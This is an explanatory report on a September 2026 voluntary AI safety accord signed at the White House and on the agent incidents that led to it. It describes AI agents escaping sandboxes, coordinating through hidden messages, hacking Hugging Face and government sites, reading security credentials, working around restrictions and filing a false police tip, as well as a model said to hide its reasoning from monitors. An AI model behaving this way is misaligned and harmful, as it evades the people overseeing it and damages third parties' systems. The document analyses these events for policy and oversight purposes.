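# The Trump administration's AI guardrails of September 2026: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence

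## What was announced on 29 September 2026, and why

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a short voluntary agreement on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of six American companies: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, xAI's Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Nvidia mainly makes chips, and the other five develop AI models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The companies promised to keep internal controls on their most capable models, have an in-house team check that those controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent board members oversee all of it.

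The leaders met over lunch at the White House. Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, Associated Press, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Lisa Su, the head of AMD, a chipmaker that did not sign, also attended. Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving the keynote at its developer conference that day.

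After a closed-door lunch, Trump took questions on the White House driveway for about half an hour with the executives lined up behind him, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The White House had not yet published the accord's text. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) sought a comment for *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* and were told "Turn on TRUTH notifications", meaning alerts from Truth Social, Trump's social network. Trump posted the accord there late in the day. It has one page of text and a second page for the signatures, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

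The term "Super Intelligence" in the accord's title comes from an executive order of the same day, in which Trump made it the government's official replacement for "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarises the order.

On 30 September, Karl Bode (2026) dismissed the accord in *Trump's New 'AI Guardrails' Are Worthless Gibberish* as a set of unenforceable recommendations, staged to suggest that these companies can regulate themselves.

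Bode and the press use the term "AI guardrails", but it fits the president's own position poorly. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump unveiled a government chatbot on the morning of the signing and promised that the government would not limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails". Two weeks earlier, he had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Boak (2026) quotes the post in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*. Not every journalist applied the word to the accord itself. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) calls the accord a set of "voluntary safety standards" and uses "guardrails" for the tighter limits that other people were calling for.

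### Frontier models, agents and self-regulation

The accord concerns companies that train or deploy frontier models. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer writes. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability when its developer makes it, so a model can be at the frontier one year and ordinary the next.

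An AI agent is a model that has a goal and uses tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, to work through many steps without a person approving each one. A chatbot's bad answer causes harm only if somebody acts on it, whereas an agent can log in to a system, copy a file or send a message by itself. A swarm is a group of many agents that run at once and divide the work.

The accord consists of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no statute obliges a company to make or keep. Such commitments are the basis of self-regulation, in which an industry writes and polices its own rules. Film ratings in the United States work this way, since the studios' trade association runs them and no statute requires them. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the companies were already doing some of what they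 promised in some form, or had promised it before.

Within hours, people disagreed about whether self-regulation suits this industry. Rugaber and colleagues asked three academics. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, said the accord balanced regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, and that companies innovate in safety as well as in capability. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that self-policing deserves so much faith, because it depends on the leading companies' intentions matching the public's interests. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wanted legal liability and regulation, and blamed a race between developers for unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on everyone else.

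Pascal's objection seems harder to answer. Jia's worry goes away if the companies mean well, but even a well-meaning company may cut a safety test short if it expects its rivals to do the same.

### From July to September

The alarm that preceded the lunch began in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents created by OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. No person directed the attack. Anthropic and Meta also reported incidents in which their models had reached beyond their test environments.

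By September the subject had reached people who do not usually follow it. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) describes a congresswoman's coffee morning in suburban New Jersey on 12 September, where his neighbours asked about data centers and "recursively self-improving" machines, meaning AI that builds better AI. They had been reading about the July attack. That month Anthropic had published a report on criminals and state-sponsored groups who used its models to design bombs and pathogens, and a former employee had claimed that the company's products could destroy humankind by 2030.

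Amodei published a 3,800-word essay on the same Saturday, calling for slower development of AI. Boak quotes the two reasons he gave, which were the growing ability of AI to build its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm like July's "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Altman agreed in a post that weekend. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote, and he specifically asked the government for help with international coordination.

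Not everyone took the executives at their word. Barrett called the warnings a misdirection play, and complained that Altman and Amodei talk like passive witnesses to a danger that somebody else should prevent. Vice President JD Vance told reporters on 14 September that companies "begging the government to regulate them" struck him as "a bit of a Trojan horse". He did not explain what he meant, but people with that suspicion usually argue that large companies welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

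PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that on 13 September Trump granted that AI needed some regulation, but gave no specifics and attributed the warnings to unidentified "negative forces". On 14 September he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that only China was happy about. Judging by his posts, he reasoned that the United States leads the world in AI, that this lead drives much of the country's growth, and that anyone who slows the industry gives a rival the advantage. "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" he added. He also said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

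That fitted his record. After returning to office in 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight. As Boak notes, he did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026, more than sixteen months later.

Data centers, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI models, were a separate grievance, and probably a more immediate one for many voters. People in both parties had come to oppose them over electricity demand, utility bills and other local effects. Reuters described the backlash as a political challenge for Republicans in the midterm elections of 3 November, five weeks after Trump signed the accord. Voters also worried about jobs and their children's education. Some Democrats saw a political opportunity. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, compared the country to a car on a dark, wet road with its headlights off, and said that Trump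 had "nodded off again".

At the driveway press conference, Trump spoke about this grievance as well as about safety. He said that the executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs, and he predicted that data centers were "going to be very popular". This assurance was only spoken, and none of the accord's four safeguards concerns data centers.

In the week before the lunch, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI. This was a small step towards the coordination that Altman had asked for. Trump played down the agreement on 29 September and said, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

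On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day Altman told CNBC that the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". Then, midway through his keynote, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

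The president had an election coming, a run of incidents that his own guests had disclosed, and a public position against limits on the industry. A voluntary accord let him respond to the incidents before the election without imposing anything. This explanation is an inference from the timing and from what he said, and the promises could still be useful even if they were made for political reasons.

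### What the signatories and officials said it was for

Trump's descriptions of the accord were not entirely consistent. He called it "almost like a constitution, in a way", and "a form of protection". He also called it "morally binding", in effect conceding that it is not legally binding. He praised the "tremendous self-policing" he was seeing, but also told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other". Under the accord, each company checks itself, hires an outside auditor and reports to its own board, but no company inspects another. The nearest thing to mutual policing is an agreement to meet regularly and work out standards.

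He did give a reason to expect the companies to behave: "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake." This appeal to self-interest has some merit, because a bad enough accident could ruin the firm responsible. It is weaker for harms that fall mostly on outsiders, as the July attack did, and that leave the company able to carry on.

Johnson described the accord more modestly and more exactly, calling it "a statement of principles" and saying that its commitments were voluntary and set out expectations. In remarks reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Vance presented the day as an example of the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, and credited Trump's leadership.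 Basu read the post as a declaration of mission accomplished. The post is also a reply to critics such as Barrett, who had accused the executives of leaving the problem to others, whether or not Sacks intended it as one.

Among the signatories, Zuckerberg gave the plainest account of the contents. When Trump pulled him forward to speak, he said that the companies would develop "robust internal controls" and that auditors would check them and report to the boards. He also said the leaders had drafted the list of principles themselves. Huang spoke about the purpose, saying, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." On that view, the accord is meant to win public confidence through safety. The view naturally suits the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that fill the data centers, though it isn't specific to Nvidia.

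Amodei backed the accord, as Sacks did, but was the least satisfied with it. Sacks treated it as an achievement, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", that the technology "has very real risks", and that the mechanism for dealing with them was "still under discussion". He had reason to be guarded, because he had asked for slower development seventeen days earlier and none of the four safeguards he signed up to concerns its pace. A company could carry out all four and train its next model as fast as before.

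Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and said that he would name someone to oversee the accord within days, after consulting the industry. Carter (2026) reported on 4 October, in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, that Trump had put his director of national intelligence in charge of a new body, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members.

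## What the accord and the executive order say

The accord is about 300 words long and has two names. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news-agency report that includes most of the accord's text, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* both call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The second name is more descriptive, because the document lists what companies promise to do about frontier models.

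Zuckerberg seems to have written the first draft. Stan, drawing on reports by Semafor and Politico, traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Johnson, who sat next to each other at the state dinner for Xi in the week before the lunch. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped gather support among the guests. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "an accord that the whole industry could come to". The accord is vague in most places, probably because several competitors had to accept it within about a week despite their disagreements.

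### The clauses in order

The document opens with the principle that each company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and should earn the trust of its customers and the public by how it does so. This principle gives each company a separate duty to take care, but does not make it liable for damage its model causes. Although Trump signed the document, it assigns no tasks to him or any agency.

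The signatories then accept that companies training and deploying frontier models need robust processes for resolving problems promptly. The accord next sets out the four layers, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes much of the wording. Each company will have internal controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of its models. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software. Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues the aims its developers intended. The in-house team must also make sure that any problems are fixed. The outside examiner may be an "auditor or evaluator". The board committee will receive reports from the people who run the controls and from those who check them.

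Both the in-house team and the outside auditor have to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended", presumably by the company. An auditor could therefore confirm that every control works as designed without judging whether the company has enough controls, or the right ones. The signatories conclude that the four layers will give the public confidence that the technology itself is working as intended, but that doesn't follow, since a model can do harm that no control was designed to catch. An auditor could read the wording more strictly and find that controls with such gaps aren't "robust", but the wording doesn't require that reading.

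The companies meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. If they ever make the accord stricter themselves, they will most likely do it through these meetings, though they can write whatever standards they like.

The document closes with two sentences about the law, which begin, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", meaning to turn them into "laws or regulations". This commits nobody to anything, because "may" leaves the signatories free to decide that codifying never makes sense, and "over time" sets no date. They don't promise to support a bill or to refrain from lobbying against one. Even a signatory who took the sentence seriously could oppose most AI legislation in good conscience, because "these steps" are only the four layers, and a law on liability or licensing would go further.

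The final sentence is firmer. It commits the signatories to the controls and audits "regardless of whether this is required of companies", so none of them can later use waiting for Congress as an excuse. It is mildly surprising that Trump signed a sentence that contemplates regulation at all, but it requires nothing of him. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is at an impasse. Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had made the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI obsolete, and he called consensus "elusive".

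### Which models and which harms

The accord does not define a frontier model. Lawmakers who regulate such models usually set a numerical threshold, such as the amount of computation used in training. The accord has no such threshold and no list of models, so each company decides which of its products count. A company could reasonably exclude a smaller, cheaper version of its best model, although that version may be nearly as capable and have far more users.

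Nvidia's position is a little odd because no clause covers chip sales, its main business, or what buyers do with the chips. Nvidia also trains some models, and the promises presumably apply to any it considers frontier models.

The accord names three areas of harm. Companies will monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". Biosecurity includes biological weapons, so it covers the pathogens that featured in Anthropic's September report. The list omits nuclear weapons, fraud, harm to children, and effects on jobs or elections, though jobs and children's education were among voters' worries. It also omits AI that builds its own successors, one of the two dangers Amodei had cited when he called for a slowdown. The word "like" makes the three areas examples, so companies may monitor for other dangers, but they have not promised to.

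The clause on hacking is stricter than a promise to monitor, because it commits the companies to a result rather than an effort. They promise to ensure that none of their models will "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". If a signatory's model breaks into a stranger's computers on its own initiative, the company has broken its promise, however good its procedures were. This makes the clause the easiest part of the accord for an outsider to check against events.

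It is also the part most plainly connected to the summer's incidents. Mascellino notes that three of the signatories had disclosed such cases. Anthropic had reported four in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. The phrase "during training and deployment" doesn't clearly cover testing, but on the most natural reading it sets the period only for monitoring. The promise about hacking would then apply to models under test as well.

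The words "in unintended ways" leave room for legitimate work. Companies hire security specialists to attack their own systems and find the weak points, and a model can help with that. The difficulty is whose intention counts. If a criminal tells a model to break into a hospital's network, the criminal certainly intends the result. The drafters probably had the developer's intentions in mind, but they didn't write that down. (Duball quotes the phrase as "in intended ways", evidently a slip, since it would turn the promise upside down.)

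### What the accord leaves out

Suppose a company's controls reveal that a new model can help an amateur make a nerve agent. The accord requires the company to remedy the "issue", but it sets no capability level or test result at which a company must add protections, hold a model back or stop training it. It also doesn't give the auditor, the board committee or the government the power to stop a release. The company could release the model first, deal with the problem promptly afterwards, and reasonably argue that it had complied with the text.

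The companies don't promise to publish anything either. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and a company need not release a summary or name its auditor. There is a decent argument for keeping parts of an audit private, because a list of a model's weaknesses would help attackers. But the signatories say the audits will give the public confidence, which seems unlikely if the public never sees the findings.

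The accord also does not require companies to tell anyone outside the company when something goes wrong. In October, the government's new oversight body separately told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The accord has no penalties, and until December it had no timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies have since agreed on dates with the government. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The dates are voluntary, like the accord, and the auditors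 have no deadline for finishing their work. The dates are still an improvement, because anybody can check in the new year whether a company has hired an auditor, if the company or the government discloses it. Under the September text, a signatory could have put off hiring one indefinitely.

Nobody could have worked out thresholds for dangerous capabilities in a week, and a one-page document is the wrong place for them. The signatories can add them later. Lack of time is a weaker excuse for the gaps on publication and incident reporting, since promises to publish a summary of each audit and to report serious incidents to the government would have taken one sentence each.

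Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the lunch, but Stan reports that neither company signed. Both companies develop their own models and sell access to models from other developers. A business using Amazon's cloud service may therefore be using a model from a signatory, such as Claude, or one of Amazon's own. The six signatories are all American, so the accord doesn't bind Chinese developers, even morally. It has no procedure for admitting new members, although Zuckerberg spoke of the whole industry.

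### The order on "Super Intelligence"

The executive order of the same day is a separate document titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch of the federal government. Mills (2026) gives this order's number as 14434.

Federal departments and agencies must use "Super Intelligence", or "SI" for short, in their official communications, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. According to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*, the instruction covers websites, reports and policy documents but does not change existing laws. The order could not have changed them, because a president cannot amend a statute by order.

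Trump chose a slower route for the statutes. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. That period ended on 28 November. A definition in federal law needs an act of Congress, so Kratsios can only propose one, which lawmakers are free to ignore. Until they adopt it, federal statutes will still use and define the term "artificial intelligence", while the agencies that carry them out will have to write "SI" in their own reports.

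The order, which Trump signed on the same day as the accord, is about naming. Stanciuc groups it with Trump's earlier renamings of a gulf and a lake. None of the order's reported instructions imposes a safety duty on a company or requires an agency to test a model or supervise a developer, so it should not be counted as a second safety measure.

The new usage has a drawback, because the word already had a different meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word widely known, used it for an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field. AI safety researchers generally use it the same way, for something that developers may build in future and that people might be unable to control. The government uses it for AI of any kind, including systems much worse than people at most things. A government website, *America's Super Intelligence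 Initiatives*, offers schoolchildren "SI literacy and training" and describes Trump's 2025 orders on data centers and technology exports as orders on Super Intelligence, though he signed them more than a year before he adopted the term.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, tell readers that "Super Intelligence" in the accord's title "refers broadly to AI". A reader who knows the older sense could otherwise easily think that six companies had agreed on rules for machines beyond human ability, when they agreed on checks for the models they already make. The new usage also confuses a separate debate. Some researchers want governments to forbid building superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, until somebody can show that it is safe, and an official who follows the order's terminology would have to describe that as a proposal to forbid AI.

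## Internal controls and in-house safety teams

The first two of the accord's four layers, the internal controls and the team that checks them, operate entirely inside each company. The outside auditor and the board committee depend on both layers because they see the models only occasionally and learn about them mostly from the staff.

### How the two layers work

A control at an AI developer is a rule, tool or approval that keeps a model or the people working on it within set limits. The accord sets out what controls should achieve and lets each company choose its own.

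A developer usually begins with capability tests, which measure whether a model can do something dangerous. ExploitGym, a test described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), has 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software. The developer also limits what an agent can reach, usually by running it in a sandbox, an isolated computer that often has no internet connection. Monitoring programs read the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Senior staff review the test results before deciding whether to release the model and which safeguards the public version will have.

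Monitoring protects outsiders best when it can stop an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model tries to escape from a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran monitors over the transcripts of recent evaluations, which can only reveal an escape after the fact. The monitors found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox software to reach outside resources, but they did find that models had exploited mistakes staff made in setting up sandboxes.

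The second layer's main job is to find mistakes like these. A good team would stage an escape attempt, check whether the alarm goes off, and time how long a person takes to respond. It would also look for experiments that no monitor covers. The board committee hears separately from this team and from the people who run the controls, so an executive who wanted to hide a fault would have to silence both groups.

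The accord asks for the auditor and the committee to be independent, but it describes the team only as "internal". The same executive could therefore hire the team's head, set its budget and choose the release date of the model the team is checking. Banks have long faced this problem, and they usually give the head of internal audit a direct line to the board and let the board decide whether to appoint or dismiss that person. The accord provides the direct line but doesn't give the board those decisions.

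Suppose the team discovers that a monitor has been skipping a whole class of experiments. It tells the engineers, who extend the monitor. The team then tests it again and reports the gap and the repair to the committee. The accord supports these steps, since it obliges the company to fix what the team finds. But it doesn't require anybody to suspend the experiments in the meantime, and it gives the team no power to do so. Whether to suspend them is probably the most important decision, because agents can work through the night.

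### What the six companies already had

Much of the first layer already existed when the companies signed. OpenAI wrote in its June proposal for a federal law that frontier developers had already adopted voluntary commitments and worked with the federal testing centre.

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, which ties the safeguards on a model to how dangerous its capabilities are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a wide range of tests the company ran under that policy before releasing the models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also dates from 2023. Under it, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on dangerous capabilities and advises the company's leaders. OpenAI's board already had a Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2026) named as overseeing the review of the July incident.

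Google published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. It defines levels of capability at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection, and Google tests for signs that a model is approaching one. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025 covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's Risk Management Framework, also from 2025, sets numerical limits on how often a model may answer dangerous questions on subjects such as biological weapons. Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, from 2025, scores a model by its capabilities, its intended use and its autonomy, and calls for more scrutiny as the score rises.

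None of the six promised anything new by agreeing to test for the dangers the accord names. But the promise that no model will hack into systems is new for all of them, because their frameworks commit them to procedures rather than a result.

The second layer adds something different for each company. OpenAI and Anthropic built their frameworks mainly around the decision to release a model, while the accord calls for them to check their controls all the time, including in experiments the public never sees. Google, Meta and Nvidia, as large listed companies, already have internal auditors for their accounts and now have to do something similar for their models. xAI probably has the most to build, since its framework covers test scores in more detail than who checks them.

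The accord is weaker in one respect than what some signatories had already written. Meta said in its 2025 framework that it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. The accord has no such commitment, so a company could delete a promise like Meta's from its own framework and still comply.

Stan reports that the companies and the government's task force agreed in December to have each in-house team in place a month before the minimum standards for technical controls. A team may therefore have no fixed standard to check against in January. The team could help write one, which would make good use of its knowledge, but it would then be checking its own work. The task force also let each company set its own minimum, and a company that already has a safety team can presumably present it as the new one.

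### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented failure of internal controls. According to OpenAI, the first incident was on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in an internal software service. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not realise how significant it was.

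On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. By 4 July the agents had overloaded the internal service and caused an outage. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed the access it knew about and later rebuilt the service. Testing then resumed, and by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again.

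The AI agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. METR and Redwood Research, research groups that OpenAI asked to investigate, counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

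Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, worried about its own data. OpenAI's investigators looked into the agents' activity only after a new alert on 19 July, and they connected it to the attack on 20 July. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, quickly once it knew, but it had learned of the attack about a week late, and the first warning signs were by then nearly two months old.

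OpenAI had a control that could have caught the agents, but it wasn't using it in these evaluations. It was already running programs that read the chain of thought in many of its training runs and in most of its internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An in-house team could have found this gap by comparing a list of experiments with a list of monitors, without having to foresee how the agents would escape.

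In a letter to OpenAI published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), state attorneys general complained that the company "failed to confirm" that its sandbox was isolated. OpenAI replied in its August account that it had tested the sandbox, and that the agents had escaped by combining flaws nobody knew about. Both accounts can be true. OpenAI had also deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards to find out how dangerous the models could be. That is a sensible way to test capabilities, but it makes the sandbox and the monitoring more important.

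A checking team probably wouldn't have fixed the failure of late May, because somebody did see the problem but the information didn't reach the people who needed it. OpenAI now has clearer rules on when to raise a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. OpenAI announced these measures a month before the signing, and they are much more specific than the accord, which calls only for companies to resolve problems promptly.

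These rules rely heavily on a model's written reasoning being honest and readable. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) points out that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September while disclosing that the model was "less monitorable" and showed signs of hiding its reasoning when aware of being monitored. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had presented better monitoring as a main part of its response to the events of July. A team doing the second layer's work should have been required to tell the board whether the control still worked for the new model.

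### Wikis, government websites and a false police tip

Outsiders found the next incidents. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, where OpenAI's agents had been writing to one another. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company acknowledged the next day that it hadn't told the public, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the company had kept quiet for weeks. Within days, Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported that the agents had used more than ten other websites that OpenAI hadn't disclosed, though their activity there did not amount to hacking.

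On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used government websites in unexpected ways, accessing public information on two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, and data from the Census Bureau. The company found no use of the commission's accounts or non-public information, and no changes to the commission's systems. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, had been investigating independently. It found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office, according to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026). The attempt failed, and the department found no sign of any impact. Transluce also found agents misusing other federal and state sites, but could not trace all of them to OpenAI.

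OpenAI said that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research on public pages, which many customers want agents to do. Not every visit to a government website is an attack, but any reasonable reading of the accord's promise about hacking would cover the attempt on the Education Department's site. OpenAI was already reviewing its agents' internet use, but Transluce supplied new details about what some of them had done on government sites.

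By its own account, Anthropic has had milder incidents. In a September assessment of the cases in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems, Anthropic stressed that each involved a single copy of the model, which never worked with other agents or hid evidence. It thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In the same assessment, however, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real.

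On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes how Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of this happened in the company's everyday internal work, so the September reassurance about ordinary use now looks a bit overstated.

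In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, so it probably did little harm. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The company described the overall impact of its incidents as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension is a real change to a first-layer control since the signing, but it probably has a significant drawback, because models are harder to test for customers' work without the live internet.

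The Philadelphia tip also shows how much the missing definition of a frontier model could matter. Anthropic could plausibly decide that Haiku, its line of small, cheap models, doesn't count as one.

### The ignored warnings at OpenAI

On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had written to top executives with warnings. In emails that the newspaper saw, they worried that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. Business Standard carries the opening of the report as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

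*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a longer summary in Chinese, includes OpenAI's reply. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said the company was committed to AI safety, took every report and concern seriously, and had internal channels for raising them. He conceded that it needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. His reply is compatible with the employees' account, since a company can have channels for concerns and still disregard the concerns raised through them.

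The employees spoke anonymously, and the measures they wanted might not have stopped the attack. But reporters saw the emails, and OpenAI had already confirmed in August that its monitors weren't running on the evaluations that went wrong. So the main complaint seems to have been correct.

OpenAI employees also told the newspaper that Brockman, who signed the accord for the company, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved.

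The accord's first layer might not have changed the outcome even if OpenAI had signed in the spring, because its wording on monitoring doesn't clearly cover testing, which was what worried the employees. A company acting in good faith would monitor testing too, but one in a hurry could leave it out, as OpenAI did, without clearly breaking its word.

Under the second layer, if the executives never intended to monitor those tests, a team that took "operating as intended" literally could have reported that nothing was wrong. A conscientious team would have reported the lack of monitoring anyway, and the company would then have had to fix it. The accord wouldn't have stopped the executives from continuing the tests in the meantime.

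The accord's effect on the two employees' case also depends on where they worked. If they belonged to the in-house checking team, the board committee would have received their findings, and the executives' answer would not have been final. If they worked elsewhere, the accord would have given them no route to the board and no protection if they went to it anyway. The committee would then have heard about their warning only if the checking team, the outside auditor or the executives passed it on.

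### Knowledge and commercial pressure

There is a good practical case for leaving these controls to the developers, because a monitor has to read an agent's reasoning as the agent produces it, and somebody has to be able to stop the run within minutes. No outside body currently has this access. METR and Redwood could study the July attack only because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and let them talk to staff. OpenAI also asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July.

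Developers also know things about their models that help them find a remedy. OpenAI's staff knew of 198 ExploitGym tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and they found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among them. The company concluded that agents facing an impossible task were especially likely to look for a way to cheat, which an inspector who visited once a year would have struggled to work out. It began training models to stop safely or ask for help.

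However, developers are not always the first to know when something has gone wrong. Hugging Face discovered the July intrusion before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, and outside researchers revealed the agents' use of the German wiki. People can see what an agent does to their systems even if they know nothing about how it works, so a company that relied only on its own monitors would miss some of what they see.

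Commercial pressure is the more serious worry. Basu notes that in the week of the signing OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. With that much money at stake, it would be very expensive to delay a model by a month because a safety team asked for it. Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, told the Times that OpenAI's security was about what he would expect from a lab that had grown so fast and cared more about beating its rivals than protecting its infrastructure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a longtime critic of the company, agreed that it had handled security badly, but thought the other AI companies were not much better.

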